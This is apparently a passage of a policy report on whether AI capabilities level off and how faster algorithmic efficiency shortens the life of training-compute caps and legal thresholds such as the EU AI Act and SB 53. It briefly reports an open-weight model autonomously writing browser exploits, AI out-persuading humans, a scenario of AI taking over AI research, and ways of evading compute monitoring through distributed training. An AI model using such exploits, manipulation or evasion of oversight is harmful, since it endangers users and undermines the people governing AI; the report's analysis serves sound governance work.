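Once a model answers every question on a test correctly, the test can't measure further improvement. METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI can do without help, has a similar problem. It times skilled people on software and research tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the time people took. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Estimating it requires many tasks that the model sometimes fails, and METR has few that are long enough. In May 2026 it warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. In that range a few results can change the estimate greatly, so a plateau and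 continued exponential growth could produce similar estimates. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still describes rapid improvement, along with growing difficulty in measuring it.

### Tests and real work

The technologist Ramez Naam thinks all these charts are misleading. Benchmarks need answers that a computer can mark, which favours tidy problems. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI manages much shorter tasks in real work than METR's trend implies. He finds that the gap widened between June and October 2026.

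OpenAI's figures show uneven progress. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that from March to October, the estimated success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of the work of writing code to serve finished models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in an October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. The models couldn't yet replace the staff. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* includes a score of 7.2% on a benchmark of legal work, up from 6.4% for the best earlier Claude model.

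This gap is a good reason to expect AI to transform work later than the benchmark charts suggest. It is a much weaker reason to expect a ceiling on capabilities, since a success rate that doubles in seven months isn't levelling off. If the gap persists for years, though, it would fit the idea that current methods stall on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically.

### What forecasters expect

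The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy researchers, along with members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. In spring 2026 it asked them about AGI, defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. To avoid disputes about when AGI has arrived, panelists estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree that it had. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it does happen by then, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Combining the experts' two figures gives a roughly 40% chance by 2050.

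The other 20% is not an estimate of the chance that AI levels off below this standard, since panelists might also have been thinking of a war, a lasting ban or slow progress. The 80% is compatible with either ceiling, because a system slightly better than a 90th-percentile lawyer, accountant and engineer could still be the best that AI ever becomes.

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In its 2023 survey, 2,778 researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, provided that science continued without major disruption. These forecasts estimate when AI will reach human level, so they too leave open how far beyond it AI can go.

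In its 2022 survey, AI Impacts asked how likely machines were to be "vastly better" than humans at all professions within 30 years of reaching human level. The median answer was 60%. But machines counted as vastly better if they were either vastly more capable or vastly cheaper, so someone who expected AI to stop at human level and then cost almost nothing to run should have given a high probability.

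The forecasters may also be too cautious. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that the panel's forecasts mostly fell far short of AI company heads' claims of imminent superintelligence. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. In November 2026 Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Levent Alpoge and Claude had proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If the proof holds up, AI helped solve one of the problems 14 years before the date in the panel's forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *What Experts and Superforecasters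 Think About the Future of AI Research*, had itself concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

If an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, it would also be very hard to argue that AI levels off at the best human performance in mathematics. Anyone arguing for a low ceiling would have to rely on evidence from other fields.

### The case that humans are already near the limit

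Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make roughly that case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to matter about as much as electricity or the internet, and to spread through the economy over decades. They write that machines can far outperform people at chess because human limitations there are severe, but they think few real-world tasks are like that. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

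A forecasting example illustrates their argument. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that occurs and 0 for one that doesn't, so lower is better. If the available evidence makes an event 70% likely, a perfect forecaster scores 0.21 on average, and a team that said 60% scores 0.22. A superintelligence with the same evidence could therefore improve on the team's average score by only 0.01. The argument's weak point is the assumption that both have the same evidence. A system that reads every local newspaper and shipping record has more evidence than the team, and given that evidence the event may be 95% likely or 10%.

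A more direct test of persuasion came in June 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, published *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction survives as they worded it, because giving to charity isn't clearly against anybody's interests. But their reason for it looks weaker, because if skilled people were already close to the limit of persuasion, AI shouldn't have been able to beat professional canvassers by so much. The study doesn't establish how much more persuasive a better model could be, and the AI it tested was still far from being able to talk anyone into anything.

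Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusion doesn't depend entirely on their prediction. They want governments to put resilience before nonproliferation. Resilience means that society can absorb misuse and accidents, for example through better computer security or closer monitoring of how people use AI. Nonproliferation means limiting who has powerful AI, as licensing and chip controls try to do. They argue that nonproliferation concentrates power, leaves society unprepared once the technology leaks, and gets harder to enforce as AI becomes cheaper. The argument is strong if the ceiling on capabilities is low but above the danger level. If the ceiling is high, a government might also need to limit development to give its defences time to catch up.

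The two men later looked for common ground with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. The two sides still disagreed about how likely that was, but they agreed that transparency, auditing and reporting by AI companies are worthwhile, and that governments should be able to track what the industry is doing.

### AI that speeds up AI research

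The main argument for a high ceiling is that AI can do AI research. If better models make researchers faster, even better models arrive sooner, and researchers take less time to solve problems that would otherwise have stalled the field for decades.

There is now some evidence that this has begun. METR investigated how much Anthropic's models speed up the company's research. Mowshowitz reports the results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's central estimate is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. The acceleration is much clearer when METR counts models that Anthropic has not released. METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the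 analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders can't check the part most relevant to whether capabilities will level off.

Research that doubles in speed won't necessarily keep accelerating on its own. In a simple model with chips and staff held fixed, each doubling of research effort brings r doublings of AI capability, and each doubling of capability doubles research effort. An initial doubling then leads to r more, then r², and so on. If r is 0.6, the total including the initial doubling is 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5 doublings, and the process dies out. If r is 1 or more, it continues until something else stops it. A company could see its research speed double in either case. In September 2026, Cunningham and co-authors concluded that the feedback was not yet self-sustaining, and METR's estimate for Anthropic is consistent with that conclusion.

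Even a self-sustaining feedback loop of automated research couldn't remove a physical limit or speed up a slow experiment. But if progress has stalled because a method has stopped yielding gains, millions of hours of automated research might find the next method. The feedback loop therefore makes a long plateau of that kind less likely. It also gives a government that plans to wait and pause later less time to act.

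### The range that remains

Any probability of a high ceiling from about 20% to 90% seems defensible on this evidence, though these bounds are a judgement and don't come from a survey or trend. Someone who says 5% has to explain why systems that already beat the best people at some mathematics, and professionals at persuasion, will soon level off in nearly every other field. Defending 99% means explaining away the modest results in ordinary office work and assuming that the feedback will overcome untested limits. Even 20% is above the one-in-six break-even point, though that point was calculated from invented payoffs.

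There is firmer evidence on whether AI would be harmless if its capabilities levelled off early. They can't level off below what existing models can do, and Bogaart and colleagues tested one of these, GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. In an offline test, it studied published security fixes that had not yet reached users and worked out how to attack six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each and without human help. The web pages it produced could read files on a visitor's computer. The same approach failed against Chrome, and stealing files is far less serious than a catastrophe. Still, at least for computer attacks, it is getting hard to believe that AI will level off before it becomes dangerous.

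## How fast algorithms become more efficient, and what that does to compute limits

Governments state compute limits in operations, but they want to control what a model can do, and a given capability takes fewer operations every year. Developers find better network designs, training methods and data, so many others can later train a model that only a handful of companies can train today. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, the same capability needs a third as much compute one year later. Central estimates of the gain in language models range from about 2x to 60x a year. A cap on training compute that would last eight years at the low end might last a year and a half at the high end.

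### Measuring the gain

The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick a test score and track the least compute needed to reach it each year. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for image recognition. They re-implemented 15 popular open-source models to see how much compute it took to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less, an efficiency gain of about 1.7x a year. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that the result depends heavily on the chosen score. Early models can reach an easy score by using more compute, so better algorithms seem to matter little. But an early model might need an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard score, which makes algorithms seem to explain almost all of the progress.

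For language models, the standard figure of 3x a year comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and scored each by how well it predicts the next word in collections of text that researchers have used for many years. They started from a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's prediction error L to its size and training data:

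L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model, D is the amount of training text, E is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants. They then multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the release date, so that a newer model behaves like a larger one trained on more text. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so the gain in efficiency is the sum of the two factors' growth rates. They found that the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.7x a year (range 1.8x to 6.3x), usually rounded to 3x.

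This estimate leaves out training stages after the main run, such as reinforcement learning. It also assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms and data at any given date. Anson Ho, the first author, concedes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that this assumption is clearly false, and that the true growth could be up to nine times slower by one critic's estimate. A recalculation with newer data widened the range to between 1.5x and 64x.

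A second estimate, from December 2025, uses the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They assume that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute F:

capability = k × ln(F) + b

The slope k measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and b represents the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Estimating k requires models of different sizes trained with the same recipe. Public data included only three such families, each a generation of Meta's Llama with four models, and their average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability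 fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

Twelve models are not much data for estimating k. The first two Llama generations give 5x and 4x a year, but Llama 3.1 gives 20x, and Ho, Denain and colleagues couldn't find out why. Their full range is 1x to 50x, where 1x means no gain. They also had too little data to check whether the gain is the same for small and large training runs, so they assumed it is.

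The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Scher estimated how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls after a model first reaches it. He combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models released from 2023 to 2025. For each of a dozen score levels, he fitted a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. At the median slope, the compute requirement fell by a factor of 16 a year. An average using weights he chose gave a factor of 57, which he rounds to 60.

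The slopes for single levels run from 2x to 30,000x. The 30,000x comes from a level that Grok 3 was the first to reach, with a huge amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less, though training had not become ten times more efficient in that week. A critic suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, another very large model, accounted for the whole result. Scher reran the analysis without them, and the median stayed at 16x while the weighted average fell to 44x. The critic withdrew that objection but still objected that newer models train more heavily towards benchmarks, and that many of them are reasoning models, whose extra compute for each answer the estimate doesn't count. The critic still expected a further 13-fold fall over the following year on the same index. Scher's overall estimate is 20x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

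### Why the answers are so far apart

Much of the disagreement over how fast algorithms improve is about what to count, and the results in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) are an example. The paper covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Between early 2023 and late 2024, progress shared by the whole field had the same effect as using 7.5 times as much compute, a gain of a little over 3x a year. But the least compute any major developer needed to reach a modest fixed score fell 50-fold in about two years, or 6x to 7x a year. With small developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold, or 60x to 90x a year.

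So one set of models yields something close to all three published rates. The 3x rate measures how much a typical model improved, while the faster rates track the most efficient model at each date. Efficiency varies widely even within one company. At the ten largest developers, models at the 90th percentile got 41 times as much from their compute as those at the 10th. Rates based on the most efficient model in a growing field therefore reflect real progress along with luck, specialisation and training aimed at the test.

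Catching up is also easier than going first. A follower knows that the goal is reachable, can often copy the method, and can train a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation). DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. But Epoch AI notes that distillation doesn't let a developer go beyond the best model that already exists. The 16x to 60x rates therefore apply only to capabilities that somebody has already reached.

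Evidence from prices supports a lower rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the eight-month halving time with two other estimates. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guesses about 4x a year, and a study of developers' prices found a gain of 3x a year after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and stronger competition. Unadjusted prices have fallen by 9x to 900x a year, depending on the benchmark and score, but *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) likewise finds that the part due to algorithms is close to the training estimate.

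Anson Ho now estimates that algorithms become 10x more efficient each year when the later stages of training are included. His 80% range is 2x to 50x, and he says his answer might change from day to day. A planning figure of 3x to 10x seems reasonable for capabilities that no one has reached yet. For matching an existing model, a careful government would assume at least 16x.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

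All these estimates treat efficiency as one number that applies to everybody. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) doubt this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' rate implies for 2012 to 2023. In small models, they removed improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute it took to reach the same error. The separate savings multiplied to 21.7x, but a model with all the improvements saved only 7.9x. Even with generous allowances for better data and other things they couldn't test, the total stayed under 100x.

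They then trained two network designs over a range of sizes: the LSTM, which was standard before 2017, and the Transformer, on which today's language models are built. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, roughly what a notable model used in 2023, the advantage is 352x. Researchers also learned to balance model size and training data better, which multiplies the gain at that scale by 3.7, and everything else multiplies it by 2.6. The total is about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it comes from the two changes whose benefit grows with compute. For a tiny run of 10^16 operations, the gain over the whole period may have been only about 20x, or some 1.3x a year, which is slower than the improvement in chips.

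This would help compute limits stay effective, because small actors would gain much less from new algorithms than large ones. But the evidence is only suggestive. The largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, so the 352x figure depends on extrapolating a trend across five orders of magnitude. The experiments also leave out reinforcement learning and take the effect of better data from other studies. Anson Ho adds that capabilities kept improving in the year before he wrote, though training compute had grown little. Better data can explain that improvement more easily than gains that depend on scale can.

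The 8,000-fold fall among small developers does not necessarily contradict Gundlach and colleagues' findings, because the two studies measured different things. Gundlach and colleagues trained every model from scratch on the same kind of text, while the small developers in Mertens and colleagues' data could use better data and the outputs of bigger models. If that is where the small developers' gains came from, they depended partly on the leaders' work, and this source of gains would run out if the leaders stopped.

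A cap might therefore slow the algorithmic progress that makes it less effective. Gundlach and colleagues expect limits on compute to slow this progress substantially, because developers could not use the gains that come with scale and would have trouble discovering them. An idea that works well at a large scale may look worthless in a small experiment. But a cap of 10^24 operations, a figure from one proposed international agreement, is nearly 80 times the scale at which they calculated the 3,360-fold gain. A company or state working just under that cap would keep most of the benefit, and only actors with far less compute would fall behind.

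### How long a cap lasts

Suppose that training a dangerous model takes C operations today, and that the requirement falls by a factor of g each year. After t years it takes C/g^t. A cap K keeps such a model out of reach for as long as C/g^t is larger than K, which gives

t = ln(C/K)/ln(g)

If C is 5 × 10^26, about what Grok 4 used, and K is 10^24, the cap starts a factor of 500 below C, and ln(500) is 6.2. This C is only illustrative, since nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need.

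| Yearly gain g | Where the rate comes from | How long the cap lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | Invented, for a world with strict limits on research | 15 years |
| 2.1x | Known design changes, extrapolated to 2023 compute | 8.4 years |
| 3x | Next-word prediction, 2012–2023 | 5.7 years |
| 6x | Combined benchmarks | 3.5 years |
| 10x | Best guess for all stages of training | 2.7 years |
| 16x | Catching up, median | 2.2 years |
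| 60x | Catching up, weighted average | 1.5 years |

Because the cap's life grows with the logarithm of C, a mistake about C matters less than a mistake about g. If a dangerous model needs ten times more compute than assumed, the cap lasts another 2.1 years at 3x a year and another 1.3 at 6x. Going from 3x to 60x cuts the cap's life by almost three-quarters. To prolong a cap, a government could therefore start by slowing research, if it can do so at all. At 6x a year, making the cap ten times stricter adds 1.3 years, while cutting the yearly gain to 3x adds 2.2.

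Peter Barnett of MIRI (not the Matthew Barnett who warned of an endless pause) is more pessimistic. He writes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need some restrictions on AI research. With the numbers in the table, the cap lasts years without such restrictions, even at 60x a year. But if a dangerous model needs only ten times as much compute as the cap allows, the cap fails after about seven months at 60x and after two years at 3x. His claim therefore holds if algorithms improve quickly and a dangerous model needs not much more compute than the cap allows, which is also when a government would be most likely to want a cap.

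The right value of g also depends on when the cap starts. The slower rates apply if it starts before anyone has trained a dangerous model, because nobody can distil one or copy the recipe. If such a model already exists, its example and outputs help everyone else, so the faster rates apply. With the same C and K, a g of 60x gives two years less protection than a g of 6x. If somebody steals or publishes the model, the cap gives no protection against it.

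Algorithmic progress can also come in jumps. Most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct came from a single design change. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the improvement from the first reasoning models was equivalent to using about ten times as much training compute. If efficiency otherwise triples each year, another jump of that size would make a compute cap lose its effect 2.1 years sooner, and a government would probably learn of the jump only afterward.

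A cap can last longer than the table suggests if the government lowers it by a factor of g each year. At 3x, a cap of 10^24 would have to fall to about 4 × 10^21 within five years, and at 6x to about 1.3 × 10^20. As the cap fell, the rule would cover more harmless projects, and inspectors would have to find smaller clusters. Barnett thinks that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model. Grok 4 gives a rough idea of when that might happen. One H100, which is far more powerful than a consumer chip, would take 28,000 years to do the computation used to train it. Training an equally capable model on one H100 in a year would therefore require a 28,000-fold efficiency gain, which would take 9.3 years at 3x, 5.7 at 6x and 2.5 at 60x. These dates are probably too early, because they assume that gains don't depend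 on scale and never run out. Any given capability must require some minimum amount of compute, though nobody knows how far away that minimum is.

### What efficiency does for leaders and followers

So far the only question has been when a dangerous model fits under a fixed cap. A rule that covers the biggest developers without stopping them works differently, and its value depends on who has which capability at what time. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, provide the standard way of thinking about this. They write a model's performance p as

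p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money spent on training compute, f_h is the number of operations that the money buys, and f_a is the performance that those operations produce. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. On a graph of performance against spending, both improvements shift the whole curve.

As training becomes more efficient, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it. This is the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same spending also buys better performance, which is the performance effect. An improvement that lets a small company copy last year's best model usually lets the biggest company build a better one. New capabilities therefore appear first at the largest spenders, then at companies with moderate budgets, and eventually among individuals.

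In its simplest form, the model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone gets better algorithms at the same time, and that nobody can use an AI model someone else trained. Pilz and colleagues then relax each assumption. Leaders have raised their spending faster than others and increasingly keep their best methods secret, so their lead should be larger than the simple model implies. But a follower with a published or stolen AI model gets its capability without training anything.

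### The two effects under each ceiling

Near a performance ceiling, more efficient algorithms can barely improve the best results, but they still reduce the compute needed to match them, so the performance effect fades while the access effect continues. Pilz and colleagues draw this conclusion for what they call performance ceilings. They give the example of handwritten digit recognition, where classifiers passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and bigger budgets have barely improved results since. They don't estimate how quickly followers catch up, but we can calculate it from the formula for the cap. An actor with a hundredth of the leader's compute needs the requirement to fall 100-fold. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, this takes ln(100)/ln(g) years, which is 4.2 years at 3x, 2.6 at 6x and 1.1 at 60x.

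For any fixed danger level, this delay is the same whether the ceiling is high or low, but the ceiling affects what the leader has by the time the follower reaches that level.

If the ceiling on capability is high, the leader will have improved further by the time others reach its earlier level. On the scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues use, 100 times as much compute adds 0.168 × ln(100), or 0.77 units of capability, somewhat more than the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, so a leader with that much more compute is about 1.4 years ahead, and it keeps that lead if both sides increase their compute at the same pace. A rule that applies to the largest spenders then still covers the most capable systems in the world, whichever rate of efficiency gain is correct.

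This depends on scale still determining which models are best. Mertens and colleagues found that compute explained 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, and that the compute behind the top model grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 over the period they studied. But their data end in March 2025, before much of the recent improvement from reinforcement learning. If the leading models now owe more to data and practice problems than to size, a rule based on training compute might miss some of them even under a high ceiling.

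A compute threshold will certainly miss the developers who follow the leader. For example, a leader may train the first model that can design a pathogen, and a few years later a hundred laboratories can train one using less compute than the threshold. Pilz and colleagues therefore claim that overseeing large developers handles the most severe risks "at least for a time". The leader's stronger models may help defenders in the meantime, though less in biology than in software, because a very capable model might not find a cure for a poison that a much weaker one designed.

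Under a high ceiling, a single compute threshold can't work well both for covering only the most capable systems and for covering everything above a fixed danger level. It should rise with the frontier for the first purpose, but fall by a factor of g each year for the second. If regulators leave it unchanged, it will catch more and more ordinary models at the frontier companies and fewer and fewer of the dangerous ones elsewhere.

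If the ceiling on AI capability is low but above the danger level, the leader will have no better system when the follower catches up. Rules on the biggest developers delay the spread of dangerous systems by a few years at most, and after that the number of people who have one depends on how many can afford it. An actor with a ten-thousandth of the leader's compute takes twice as long to catch up as one with a hundredth, or 5.1 years if algorithms become 6x more efficient each year. Cheaper chips shorten the wait for anyone limited by money. If the number of operations a dollar buys doubles every two years, as it has for AI chips, an actor with a hundredth of the leader's budget catches up in 3.2, 2.2 or 1.0 years instead of 4.2, 2.6 or 1.1, depending on how fast algorithms improve.

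The faster catch-up rates are probably the relevant ones, because the leader's model exists and others can learn from it. A plateau might slow efficiency gains, since investors may lose interest in a field that has stopped advancing, and much of the research that makes training cheaper would then lose its funding. But companies also profit from offering the same product at a lower price, so a plateau could just as well shift researchers from improving capability to improving efficiency.

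Even at a ceiling, leaders keep the advantage of running more copies of the model, and running them faster. That could be enough to defend computer networks, since much of that work is checking enormous amounts of code. But extra copies may not help where attack is much easier than defence.

If the ceiling on AI capability is below the danger level, C has no value and the formula can't be used. A cap on training then delays small companies longer than anyone else.

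### Getting more from a model after training

Even a cap that keeps up with better algorithms covers only training, and a developer can also improve results by using more compute when the model runs. The model can reason for longer, or produce many answers and keep the best. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this as one of the ways capabilities now improve after training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists it as something training thresholds don't capture, along with distillation and fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a new purpose and typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute.

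Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that training a model with 10 to 100 times more compute can cut the compute needed for each use about tenfold. If the trade-off works equally well in reverse, a developer under a cap could match a model trained with 10 to 100 times more compute by using ten times more compute on every answer. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, this would shorten a cap that would otherwise last 5.7 years by 2.1 to 4.2 years. This is a rough guide at best, because the trade-off varies by task and holds only up to a point.

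How much efficiency gains weaken compute limits depends on how much inference it takes to do harm. Barnett suggests that if dangerous results take a great deal of inference, they may be feasible only on large clusters that inspectors already watch. Scher thinks inference usually costs too little to matter, and cites a study in which language models produced working software exploits for about $24 each. They may both be right about different dangers, since writing one exploit takes little inference, while replacing an AI company's research staff means running a great many copies of a model for months.

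A government could respond by also regulating large amounts of inference. But *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that identifying dangerous inference by compute alone would become less effective over time, as a training threshold does. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to run a capable model, so regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold.

If the ceiling on AI capability is high, extra inference doesn't change who is ahead, because the leaders also have the most chips for inference. If the ceiling is low, extra inference may help a follower close the last of the gap, so the delays of 4.2, 2.6 and 1.1 years are more likely to be too long than too short.

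### Training spread over many sites

A cap also has to be enforceable. Inspectors look for large data centres, so a developer might escape notice by spreading one training run over many small sites connected by the internet. This used to be impractical because the chips in a training run exchange huge amounts of data, but newer methods let the sites work separately for longer between exchanges. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) simulated such a run and found that it could exceed a cap of 10^24 operations even under the hardware limits proposed alongside the cap, at about three times the cost of training in one place.

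That is a prediction from published scaling results, and an actual secret project would also have to buy the chips, hide the data traffic and keep its staff quiet. Barnett says governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size at which monitoring begins, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or giving the job to intelligence agencies. He concedes that a competent adversary might disguise the traffic, and that monitoring smaller clusters means intruding on more people.

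Distributed training doesn't reduce the compute that a dangerous model needs, so by itself it mainly helps actors who can afford a lot of chips. Better algorithms do reduce that compute, which makes distributed training easier every year. If efficiency triples each year, a hidden project that needs 900 sites today would need 300 next year and 100 the year after.

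## Compute thresholds in law and the capability limits proposed alongside them

The compute thresholds covered here, which governments have adopted, determine which developers must test their models, secure them and report to the authorities. A developer that meets these requirements may train a model of any size, whereas a cap of 10^24 operations would ban every larger training run. Better algorithms therefore cause fewer problems for these thresholds than they would for a cap, since an outdated reporting threshold only leaves the authorities less well informed.

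### The thresholds and what they trigger

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes the rules that the European Union and the United States adopted first. California and New York have since added their own.

| Rule | Threshold | What a developer above it has to do | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
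| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Notify the government, report security measures, share the results of safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish safety information about new models, report critical incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Much the same as in California | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if it took more than 10^25 operations to train. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold if it considers the model just as risky. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission can evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3%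 of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, some of these requests covered how providers secure their models, arrange outside evaluations and monitor the models after release.

The American order lasted less than 15 months before President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, as Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025) note in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. California's legislature had meanwhile passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which covered models above 10^26 operations that also cost more than $100 million to train, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which mostly requires transparency. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish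 a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency bills that Anthropic supported.

### The record so far

The number of models above the European threshold is uncertain because many developers don't publish their training compute. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) relays a count of more than 30 in May 2026. That is probably too low, since Epoch AI had already counted over 30 by the middle of 2025. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26.

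The AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold without new legislation when algorithms or chips improve, but the Commission doesn't seem to have used this power so far. In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, also supported a revision. An internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but by April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change. In July the EU amended the AI Act, postponing many duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* reports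 that the duties for the largest general-purpose models stayed on schedule.

California's process for updating its threshold is weaker. From 2027, a state department must recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, but the legislature decides whether to make them.

There seem to be no reliable public figures for the cost of compliance, but a rough calculation shows how the burden could depend on the size of a training run. At the estimated price per operation of Grok 4's training, 10^25 operations cost about $10 million. If testing and paperwork cost $2 million per model, an invented figure, they would add 20% to the cost of that run but only 0.4% to the cost of a run as large as Grok 4's. Cheaper chips increase the relative burden on smaller developers, because 10^25 operations become cheaper while evaluations may not.

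The authorities also have to trust what developers tell them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent technical way to check reported compute or detect unreported training runs. The Commission can demand documents and fine a company for lying, which should deter a large firm with European customers but would deter a secret project much less.

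### Is compute a good proxy for risk?

Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that these laws rest on a mistake. She says the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that governments overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. She noted that no model deployed at the time had reached the threshold in the American order. In her view, the order ignored the harms of existing systems because of a belief about future ones. Grok 4 has since passed that threshold, but this doesn't affect her main argument.

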